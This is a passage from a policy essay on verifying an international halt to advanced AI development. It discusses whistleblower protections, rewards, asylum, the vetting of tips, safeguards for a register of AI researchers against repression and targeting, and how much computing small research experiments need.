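A third route is legislation in the House of Representatives. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* described a draft "Great American AI Act" that includes whistleblower protections. Its sponsors have since split it into eleven bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Depending on the final wording, it could give Californian AI workers either more protection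 or less protection than SB 53 does.

### When a report is a crime

None of the existing laws in the table protects a report to a foreign government or an international agency outside the EU. Suppose an engineer at an American company discovers that it is secretly doing banned research. If one of these laws covered her, she could safely give documents about it to a federal agency, but she might go to prison for sending them to the Technical Body or to Chinese officials helping to verify the agreement.

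American trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official to report a suspected crime, but it does not mention foreign or international officials. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, passing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government can bring up to 15 years in prison. A Chinese engineer would risk more, because China's criminal law punishes supplying state secrets or intelligence to organisations abroad, in the gravest cases with life imprisonment or death. A 2023 revision of China's counter-espionage law extended the definition of spying to cover any documents or data that concern national security.

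This gap does most harm when the home government is running the covert project, because the domestic regulator may then be the worst place to report it. Article X would oblige members to stop prosecuting whistleblowers. Each state would have to amend its laws on espionage, official secrets, trade secrets and export controls to add a clear exception that defendants could cite. In the early 1990s Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, proposed something similar for nuclear disarmament. Every state would pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority, but no nuclear-armed state has passed one.

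Governments are more likely to accept a narrow exception. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on what a report may contain. A whistleblower could describe the violation in general terms and supply leads for investigators, but could not hand over models, data or code. Our engineer could reveal which team was testing a new training method, and since when, without giving China the method. This limit would also help courts distinguish whistleblowers from spies, though investigators would have to find more of the proof themselves.

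### Getting a report past a hostile government

Article X requires the Technical Body to maintain secure channels that accept anonymous reports, and each member to set up a domestic channel that connects with them. A website might be enough for a worker who has a private computer and no reason to fear the police. Baker and colleagues point out that the usual tools for secure communication protect messages in transit, but they do not help someone whose computer is bugged or who is filmed while typing.

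They propose a building near the workplace, secured by the verifying side, where employees can talk in person to the verifying side's staff. If only whistleblowers went there, visiting would identify them. The agreement would therefore require employers to send relevant staff regularly, and everyone would stay for the same length of time. The burden would be modest for the specialist pool. If 5,000 specialists each spent half an hour there twice a year, that would take 5,000 hours, which three rooms in constant use could provide in about 210 eight-hour days. More rooms would be needed in practice because specialists live in many cities. Baker and colleagues note that TSMC, which manufactures chips, and Amazon's cloud division each employ about 100,000 people, so such companies could limit visits to the most relevant staff.

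A government might send impostors or leave people out. The verifiers could check visitors against publications and professional profiles, and test whether they know what their job requires. Each impostor would also be another person who might reveal the deception.

The visits could uncover violations that employees do not recognise. Someone may work on an undeclared project for months, assuming that the company has declared it. Under the procedure that Baker and colleagues describe, the company loads its declarations, including its training code and which chips it has assigned to each project, onto a personal computer. The employee reads the parts about their own work while one representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. The verifier takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files, to check that the company has made the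 same declarations elsewhere. The employee can then tell the verifier in private whether the declarations are true. Even an engineer who does not know the rules could report that their main project is missing from the declarations.

These measures don't reach people whom a government has kept off every list. They would also fail if home-state observers sat in on the private conversations, as Article IX might allow for interviews. Even when the channel works, the Technical Body's duty to protect whistleblowers' identities conflicts with its duty to share everything it receives with the United States and China. Removing a Chinese engineer's name from a report on a Chinese government project would do little to hide the engineer's identity if only three people had run the experiment. Whistleblower reports need to be exempt from the rule on unfiltered sharing.

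### Protection after the report

Whistleblowers often lose their anonymity when investigators act on a report, and employers find ways to punish them even where the law forbids it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had reported fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing, but outsiders cannot easily verify this.

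Scher and colleagues would make mistreatment of a whistleblower a separate violation of the agreement. Prohibited retaliation would include dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, imprisonment and violence. Other members could then object to the mistreatment even if nobody had proved the original report. They would still have to learn of the mistreatment, which could be difficult if it happened in a secret prison.

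Governments can also reach whistleblowers who have left the country. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, secretly photographed equipment there and took the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in London in 1986. Before the paper published his account, an Israeli agent persuaded him to travel to Rome, where other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and Israel has barred him from emigrating since his release in 2004.

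Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu was not reporting a breach of it. Article X would not clearly have protected him either, because it covers people who inform the coalition or a member government, and he went to a newspaper. His case shows that a whistleblower who reaches a friendly country may still need guards and advice about travel. His photographs also show the value of physical evidence, because they allowed nuclear experts to check his story before publication.

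Article X requires members to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, provide them with travel documents and coordinate their journey. Existing refugee law may not cover these whistleblowers. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group, and reporting illegal AI research doesn't clearly fall under any of these grounds. Scher and colleagues suggest that states may need to amend or supplement the convention.

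Two American laws provide precedents for admitting people with sensitive knowledge. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed up to 100 people a year to settle in the United States if their admission served national security or intelligence work. That limit includes relatives, so if every defector brought three family members, only 25 defectors could come each year. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 made up to 750 visas available to scientists with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology, not counting spouses and children. Quotas of this size would probably be enough for whistleblowers from a pool of a few thousand AI specialists.

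However, both laws selected people who were useful to the United States, while an AI agreement would also have to protect a cleaner or an accountant who reported a hidden laboratory. Asylum for specialists could also make China suspect that the United States was using the scheme to recruit Chinese AI talent. Resettling people in a neutral third country would reduce that worry.

### Paying for information

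The best-known reward programme is the SEC's. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. According to Scher, it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people reported that the investment firm Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The firm settled for $415 million and the three received $83 million, or 20%.

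Most research on fraud suggests that rewards bring in useful reports. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often entitles them to a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found similar effects in lawsuits under the same Act. Larger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined or the parties settled a larger share of them. If rewards had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, that share should have fallen.

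Rewards may also prevent violations. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that the Dodd-Frank programme had reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to such rewards. British financial regulators reviewed the American programmes in 2014, before both of the more favourable studies of the 2020s, and found no evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of reports.

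In an experiment that Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel published in 2010, rewards for reporting misconduct mattered most to people who did not find it very offensive. For those who did, a sense of duty was a strong enough motive, and a small payment could even put them off reporting. An engineer who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone may therefore need protection more than money. People who have agreed to join a covert AI project probably do not believe that, and a reward might sway some of them.

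In a fraud case, the authorities can pay the whistleblower out of the fine, but exposing a covert state project may bring in no money, so the members would need a fund for rewards. Suppose a specialist expects reporting to cost them $3 million in future earnings and sees a 50% chance that investigators will confirm the report. If the reward is paid only on confirmation, it would have to be $6 million for the specialist to break even on average (3 / 0.5). Governments could easily afford that, since the SEC paid one person nearly $279 million in 2023. Someone who risks prison, or whose parents would stay behind, might not report for any realistic sum.

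Neither the draft agreement nor the pending American bill sets a reward for whistleblowers. The bill only protects them from retaliation (Legal 500). Article X of the agreement mentions "incentives" but doesn't specify payments, and Scher and colleagues explain that payments might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

China and the United States both already pay for tips, though governments resent it when a rival pays their citizens. Since 2022 China has had formal rules for rewarding people who report threats to national security, with 100,000 yuan or more for the most valuable tips. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people since 1984, many of them foreigners.

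One reply is that a state that joins the agreement has itself outlawed the research, so a citizen who reports it is upholding the country's own promise. This is convincing when a company or a rogue agency has broken the rules. It will carry less weight with national leaders who ordered the violation, because they also decide who counts as a traitor. It also doesn't resolve the worry that intelligence services would use rewards to recruit spies. Someone who has secretly taken foreign money is open to blackmail and may go on to sell secrets unrelated to AI.

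A joint fund run by the Technical Body would reduce that risk, especially if it paid only for information about violations. Members could also start by replacing whistleblowers' lost earnings, which looks less like a bounty and still removes one of the main reasons for staying silent. They could add rewards later if compensation brought in few reports.

### Checking tips and catching inventions

An open channel will receive many useless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in financial year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It gave awards to 47 people that year, mostly for information from earlier years. The Technical Body would need staff to sort reports quickly. It could rarely resolve a report by sending inspectors, because Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one member's territory.

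Some people will invent stories, and the prospect of asylum can tempt them to do so as much as money can. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, reached Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans, who gave him the code name Curveball, passed about a hundred reports to the United States but kept American officers from questioning him. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the story to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Curveball had invented it, and he admitted this to *The Guardian* in 2011.

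Simple checks could have exposed him. After the invasion, American investigators found that he had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the laboratories. A few days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited the site he had described and found a wall where he had said trucks drove in and out. American analysts had also counted another Iraqi defector as support for his story, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled that man a fabricator. The agency's warning had not reached the people who prepared the speech.

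When staff receive a tip about AI research, they should first use employment records and the register to check whether the whistleblower had the access they claim. They should then ask for details that others can check, such as where the chips are, who paid for them and when the experiments began. Someone who was not in the first conversation should question the whistleblower again. The most valuable confirmation is evidence that could not have come from the whistleblower, such as a rental bill or an account from a colleague who has never met them.

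Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently, which removes most of the incentive to lie. Asylum cannot work the same way, because a genuine whistleblower may need to leave the country at once, before anyone has confirmed the allegation. Members could grant temporary protection immediately and withdraw it later only if they found that the person had lied deliberately rather than made an honest mistake.

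An insider's departure can force a government to disclose secrets before the insider has said anything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had ordered Mahdi Obeidi to keep the centrifuge plans, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq apparently feared what he might reveal. Within days it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it led inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of weapons documents.

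In Amman, Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide, but they seldom mentioned his claim about the weapons, which became widely known only when *Newsweek* reported it in early 2003. Searches after the invasion largely confirmed his account. A whistleblower programme should therefore record everything a witness says and share it in full with the people who judge the case, including statements that suggest there is no violation. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after the government promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

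### Reporting in a repressive state

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a repressive state can keep a large secret. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed them. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later wrote that it had more than 30,000 employees. Western governments were suspicious, particularly after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. But no insider gave them a detailed picture until about 15 years after Biopreparat was created.

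That insider was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he travelled to France on business, contacted the British embassy in Paris and defected. He described a network of institutes and work on an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. His account was detailed enough to convince British specialists, and in 1990 the British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev. When their experts visited four sites in January 1991, including Pasechnik's own institute, their hosts denied everything. Despite his evidence, Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992, more than two years after he defected and after a change of government.

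Tens of thousands of people kept the secret for several reasons. Many knew only a cover story about vaccines or crop protection. Few could travel abroad, and those who did usually had family at home. Alibek also recalled believing that the United States had its own secret programme, which made his work seem like self-defence. Staff on a covert AI project might believe the same about a rival. Reliable checks on the rival would weaken that belief, provided the staff could learn the results.

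Most whistleblowers from such a state would probably be people who were already abroad or could find a reason to go. Governments know this. The technology news site The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's owner was holding the passports of some employees. A state could make reporting much harder by keeping all its leading specialists at home, though other governments would notice that the specialists were missing from foreign conferences.

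Scher proposes that heads of government make reporting easier by publicly declaring covert AI research a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it, and encouraging staff to report it. He cites a precedent from 1973, when the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to tell him about any activities outside the agency's legal charter. Their reports filled nearly 700 pages and described break-ins, wiretaps of journalists and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Schlesinger wanted this information, but a leader who had approved a covert AI project would not want it reported. Such a leader would lose nothing by making the declaration, but subordinates could still quote it when they refused to take part or explained why they had reported the project.

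Baker and colleagues doubt that rewards, asylum and social norms would overcome a major state effort to divide up knowledge and select loyal staff, and the Soviet case supports their view. But a covert project that hires only the most trusted people, tells each of them little and forbids them to travel will have fewer good researchers to choose from, and those it hires will find it harder to learn from each other's experiments.

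## Protecting researchers from misuse of the checks

Checks can be invasive for researchers even if no inspector enters a laboratory. A frontier specialist on the register would have to account for every job and answer foreign officials' questions each year, while an intelligence service might be reading their messages and talking to their friends. If 1% of 5,000 specialists were violators, the 4,950 who had done nothing wrong would face the same scrutiny.

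Sting operations, which Scher ranks last of his eight methods for finding covert projects, would go further. Officials would pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join. They would deceive and tempt people who might otherwise never have broken the rules, though they would not enter any laboratory. By contrast, Scher regards whistleblower programmes as minimally invasive and hard to misuse.

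Human rights law gives researchers little protection from a foreign government. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with anyone's privacy or correspondence. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but has long said it does not apply to American actions abroad. An AI agreement would therefore need its own protections.

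### Ways to misuse the checks

Scher accepts that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the checks for political repression, suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and theft of secrets. He adds that well-meaning officials could also harm lawful research by applying the restrictions badly.

A government could easily use the agreement to disguise repression. To silence a critic in the AI field, it could call her a suspected violator, question her colleagues and stop her travelling, then tell other governments that it was enforcing the agreement. The possible penalties make this risk more serious. Scher and colleagues think that punishments may need to be severe, and suggest that states consider extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

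The history of cryptography shows how security rules can hold back useful research. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption, which now protects ordinary online payments, as a "defense article" under its arms export rules. Over the decades it has also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as precedents for controlling AI research, but the rules also made it harder for researchers to publish. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had to sue the government for the right to publish an encryption program.

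Information collected through surveillance can also be used for other purposes. Immigration and tax officials would find a list of highly paid specialists and their movements useful, and criminals or foreign spies might steal it. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including details about their relatives. American officials blamed China.

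### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

In March 2007 the UN Security Council published the names of people involved in Iran's nuclear and missile work, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007). They included the physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence suspected of leading a covert weapons programme. Fakhrizadeh's name had not been widely known even in Iran, according to the United States Institute of Peace. The Council's *Resolution 1747* (2007) also told all states to report when a listed person entered or crossed their territory. This international system for tracking named scientists closely resembled the monitoring of "whereabouts" in the version of Article IX on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

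Abbasi-Davani narrowly survived an assassination attempt in 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran. Fakhrizadeh died in a roadside attack near Tehran in November 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* attributes six killings before the 2025 war to Israel, most of them between 2010 and 2012. That total is consistent with *Adversaries of Iran Said to Be Stepping Up Covert Actions* (Shane, 2012), which counted five deaths between 2007 and January 2012, before Fakhrizadeh's.

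Counts for June 2025 vary. The Israeli military named 11 scientists it had killed, an Iranian diplomat gave a total of 16, and the Institute identified 19 dead. The Institute found no evidence that the eight who were not on the Israeli list had belonged to the weapons organisations. One of them was the wife of a scientist on the list, and another was an AI expert who may have died because of an explosion in a neighbouring building. Many relatives also died. Dawn reported that one scientist survived a strike on 13 June that killed his 17-year-old son, but died in a later one.

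Iranian officials have accused the UN of helping the killers of Iranian nuclear scientists. Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who managed procurement at the Natanz enrichment plant, had recently met IAEA inspectors when a bomb attached to his car killed him in January 2012. Iran's deputy UN ambassador spoke of a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the sanctions list and IAEA interviews to identify their targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*. In July 2025, an Iranian consul general alleged that IAEA staff had supplied scientists' addresses, according to Singh (2025), *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*.

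No public evidence confirms either allegation, and Iran had a motive to discredit the IAEA. The 2007 list did not name Ahmadi Roshan or the two physicists killed in 2010. Israel also had its own sources. In 2018 its agents stole an archive from Tehran that included minutes of meetings where senior weapons scientists discussed how to hide their work.

Such suspicions could harm an AI agreement even if they were false, because they give a government a defensible reason to refuse interviews. Iran had already refused to let the IAEA interview Fakhrizadeh by March 2007, before most of the killings, so the killings probably do not explain its original decision. It was still refusing in 2015, according to The Washington Times (2015), and by then it could cite the killings of several scientists. The IAEA's director general said the Agency could finish its inquiry without interviewing Fakhrizadeh.

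Attacks on scientists also make other forms of monitoring less reliable. Iran International, citing *The Telegraph*, reported that after the June 2025 war Iran moved most of its surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses and replaced those who taught at universities. Peierls's method of checking whether physicists were still in their usual university posts would be misleading in Iran today, because scientists hiding from assassins disappear from those posts just as scientists who join a secret project do.

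The core tier of an AI register would be especially dangerous if misused, because it would rank people by how much a project depends on them. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists deprived Iran of expertise and management experience that it will struggle to replace. A state that wanted to do the same to a rival's AI programme would start with the 300 or so people in the core tier.

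### The China Initiative

Researchers can also come to fear the country they work in. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft that benefited China. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but acknowledged that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

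Yu Xie and colleagues studied its effects in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They tracked scientists of Chinese origin through the affiliations listed on their papers, and found that annual departures from the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and rose faster after 2018. They also reported a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin from December 2021 to March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

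The initiative probably explains only part of this. Departures were already increasing before 2018, Chinese universities were recruiting, and the pandemic disrupted many careers. An advocacy group ran the survey, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer.

Two other studies help with these problems by comparing groups of scientists. A 2021 survey by University of Arizona researchers and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, found that 51% of scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists. A 2024 analysis by Ruixue Jia and colleagues covered more than 113,000 scientists before and after the US National Institutes of Health began similar investigations in 2018. After the investigations began, the productivity of scientists with Chinese collaborators fell relative to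 that of scientists with collaborators in other countries.

A register of AI specialists would affect many people in a similar position. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. If these researchers thought officials treated Chinese origin as grounds for suspicion, some would leave, perhaps for countries with weaker monitoring, and those who stayed might be afraid to report a violation. Safeguards that reduce this fear would also help detect violations, which partly makes up for the safeguards' drawbacks.

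### Clear rules for researchers

A narrow definition of banned research protects lawful work but lets some progress continue. Suppose the ban covered only methods that cut the computation needed for a given result by at least half. Researchers could legally develop ten methods that each cut it by 10%. If the savings combined fully, they would cut the computation by 65% (1 − 0.9^10), more than a single banned method might. The authorities could limit this progress by classing the smaller improvements as controlled research and adding up their effects.

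Researchers who are unsure whether a project is allowed need a way to get a ruling before they start. Article VIII of the draft already assigns a division of the Technical Body to answer their questions about what is restricted, but it does not say that the answers are binding. A binding ruling would protect researchers who had described their plans honestly. If the division later banned the work, they would have to stop but would face no penalty for work already done.

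The case of Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, shows why researchers need protection. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding links with China in a grant application. They dropped the case a year later, after an official at the Energy Department said the department had not required him to disclose those links.

Binding rulings would sometimes protect a project that turned out to be dangerous, because the effects of research are hard to predict. Applicants would also have to trust the division with unpublished ideas. But rulings would also help investigators. Scher points out that if researchers must register their plans in advance, a later violation means either that the authorities misclassified the work or that someone deliberately avoided the process. Violators could no longer plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rules.

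### What the register may hold

The safest way to protect personal information is not to collect it. The authorities could limit the register as follows:

| Information | Use in detection | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Name, employer, job title and relevant past work | Noticing job changes and choosing people to interview | Keep for everyone listed |
| Home address | Sending invitations | Store separately, for the few staff who send them |
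| Travel and whereabouts | Noticing that specialists are gathering somewhere | Collect only on named suspects, for a fixed period, with a judge's approval |
| Interview notes | Comparing accounts from different years | Seal after five years unless a case is open |
| Religion, politics and ethnic origin | Very little | Never hold |

The limit on tracking whereabouts would weaken detection the most. Officials would no longer notice if six specialists who weren't under suspicion kept travelling to the same small town. They might still discover the group through a whistleblower, a rental bill or an inconsistency in an interview, but probably later. Sealing old notes would weaken detection less, because a judge could unseal them if new evidence appeared.

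These limits would mainly prevent the agreement from adding home addresses, confirmed expertise and a ranking by importance to what is already public about specialists. They would not make specialists anonymous, because AI companies publish lists of contributors, and both the United States and China could compile registers of their own.

Penalties for leaks would deter some staff from selling or misusing this information. Article X of the draft makes it a violation to disclose a whistleblower's identity without authorisation, and the drafters could extend that rule to everyone on the register. Staff who feared prosecution might hesitate to pass useful information to inspectors, so the rule should list the people with whom they may share it. Penalties would do little to deter foreign hackers, who are usually beyond the reach of the courts, and this is another reason to hold less information.

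### Legal rights for people under suspicion

Everyone selected for an interview should be able to bring an independent lawyer, whether or not an official from their home state observes. The lawyer could object to questions about trade secrets, politics or family. But lawyers will often advise silence, and a lawyer who represents a whole team could help its members coordinate their accounts. Giving each person a separate lawyer, whom neither their employer nor their government has chosen, would reduce the risk of coordination.

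Researchers would have less reason to stay silent if prosecutors could not use their answers against them, except to prosecute them for lying. This immunity could make some violators harder to convict. In 1990 an American appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide involved in secret arms sales to Iran, because his testimony to Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Immunity is probably still worthwhile, because verification depends more on finding a prohibited project than on imprisoning its staff.

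People also need a way to challenge mistakes. In 2009, the Security Council established an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its Al-Qaida sanctions list. Most people who have completed that process have come off the list. The Iranian scientists had only a weaker procedure run by UN staff.

Someone listed on the AI register by mistake could appeal for removal, and a genuine specialist could appeal to have an unfounded suspicion withdrawn while staying on the register. To contest a suspicion, a researcher must know what it is, but revealing the evidence might expose an informant. A security-cleared lawyer could see the secret material and argue the researcher's case without passing it on. Some violators would win their appeals, but the authorities could reopen a case if they found new evidence.

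### Keeping the register away from military targeting

The draft does not expressly forbid attacks on researchers. Article XII allows states to take "Protective Actions" against efforts to build superintelligence, including military action to destroy AI hardware. Scher and colleagues' examples all concern equipment, facilities or computer systems, and nothing suggests that they want states to kill scientists. But the list of permitted actions is open-ended, and states must minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Other parties also agree not to retaliate against measures that meet the article's conditions.

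The agreement could prohibit parties from killing, injuring, abducting or threatening researchers or their families. This would make violations hardly any harder to detect. It might weaken deterrence, since some people would avoid a covert project if they thought it could get them killed. But if researchers expected attacks, governments would be more likely to hide their researchers, as Iran did.

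A separate rule should keep the register away from military planners. Article X's rule on unfiltered sharing with the United States and China explicitly covers registers. The Technical Body could instead keep the full list and answer specific questions, such as whether a named person has reported a new job. The two governments could not then search the whole register for patterns, so the Technical Body's own analysts would have to do that.

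Even this separation would be hard to guarantee. In both countries, the intelligence services that check compliance also help the armed forces choose targets, and no outsider can confirm that an analyst has not passed on a name. A ban on attacking researchers may be more effective than a ban on sharing their names, because other states are more likely to notice an attack.

### Paid alternative work

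Paying specialists to do permitted research would compensate them for their lost careers, but it could also be used to control them. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast, which brought German rocket engineers to the United States after the Second World War, as a precedent for "controlling researchers by simply paying them well". A government could also put pressure on researchers who criticised it by threatening to stop their salaries.

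An independent fund could offer specialists multi-year contracts that it could end only for proven misconduct. This could make violations harder to detect, because officials could not threaten to withhold pay from someone who refused to answer questions. The fund should also leave specialists free to take other lawful jobs, so that accepting the money remains a choice.

### Whether the alternative is worse

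Scher and colleagues reply that unrestrained AI development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than their agreement does. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history and might make their rule permanent. A halt, they say, would give societies time to create institutions that could prevent this. They accept that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but think shared international control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the danger.

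A critic may reject the argument about tyranny because it assumes that superintelligence is both achievable fairly soon and controllable. If superintelligence is far off, the agreement would definitely impose surveillance now to prevent an unlikely tyranny later. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence in time, so their main reason for a halt is the risk of extinction. The argument about tyranny covers the case in which developers do learn to control it.

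The agreement would also concentrate power in the American and Chinese governments, which would lead the body that decides which research to ban. Governments could keep using existing AI systems, including for surveillance. A Chinese researcher who lives under a one-party state might reasonably worry more about giving that state new powers than about a future company.

The reply also compares the agreement only with having no agreement. Someone who fully accepts the reply still has to decide whether officials should record where 5,000 people travel, or whether the agreement should forbid killing them. Most of the safeguards above would leave the limits on chips and research intact, so the danger of superintelligence is a reason to omit them only if they would prevent the authorities from finding covert projects.

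## Where few people or AI systems can do the research

Intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes work best when a project needs many rare specialists, because officials can follow, question or protect each of them. But a few researchers may be able to make important advances with small experiments, and AI systems may take over work that now needs human specialists.

### Experiments on a few chips

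*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing new methods require. It lists 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and noted the capacity of the hardware.

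Researchers developed about half of the innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. About half also took less total computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which Scher puts at about 10^21 FLOP.

On the draft agreement's own assumptions, the 16 H100s that it leaves unmonitored perform 10^21 FLOP in about 17.5 hours. Some famous innovations took even less:

| Innovation | What it does | Hardware used, in H100s | Published experiments, in FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
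|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of today's language models | 0.1 | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 0.2 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 2.6 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's parameters, and the other values that training keeps in memory, among many chips | 51 | Negligible | Needs more than 16 chips |

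ZeRO is one of nine innovations on the list that took almost no computation in total. Methods of this kind often make an existing calculation more efficient without changing its result, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. Testing them at scale can still take many chips for a short time, so a limit on cluster size would obstruct those tests.

The times in the table leave out failed experiments, which the papers rarely report. If the full research effort took 20 times as much computing as the published part, a project of 10^21 FLOP would occupy 16 chips for about two weeks. That would still be quick, and the cluster legal to own. Scher says eight H100s are more than an average consumer owns but "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

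Tightening the limit would help only a little. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might have to lower it to eight H100s, but about half of Barnett's innovations would fit under that limit too. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory per cluster. Sixteen H100s contain exactly that much, so they would remain unmonitored. The newer H200 has more memory, so anyone could keep at most nine outside a declared facility, but nine could perform 10^21 FLOP in about 31 hours. The new limit is meant to stop large training runs spread over many small sites, and it hardly affects small experiments.

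Barnett's study probably underestimates how much computing research needs. He counted the experiments that introduced each innovation, but not all the later work that confirmed it in larger models. He also had to leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, which can run much larger experiments. And he counted every innovation equally, so the half that needed little computing might have been less important. The transformer is an exception, since it needed some of the least computing of any innovation on the list and was probably the most important.

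Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took more than negligible computation, the total per innovation rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be about 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s two years. New ideas may not need that much computation, however, so the trend may not make verification easier. It describes researchers who had plenty of chips, and Barnett expects that people with fewer would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

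### Ideas that need large tests

A small experiment may not reveal how valuable an idea is. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers had reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350.

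Their other main example is how to divide a given amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for this, based on fairly small models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that it gave too little weight to data. The two rules perform similarly at the scale of the original tests, but at 2023 levels of computation the newer one reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new rule together account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

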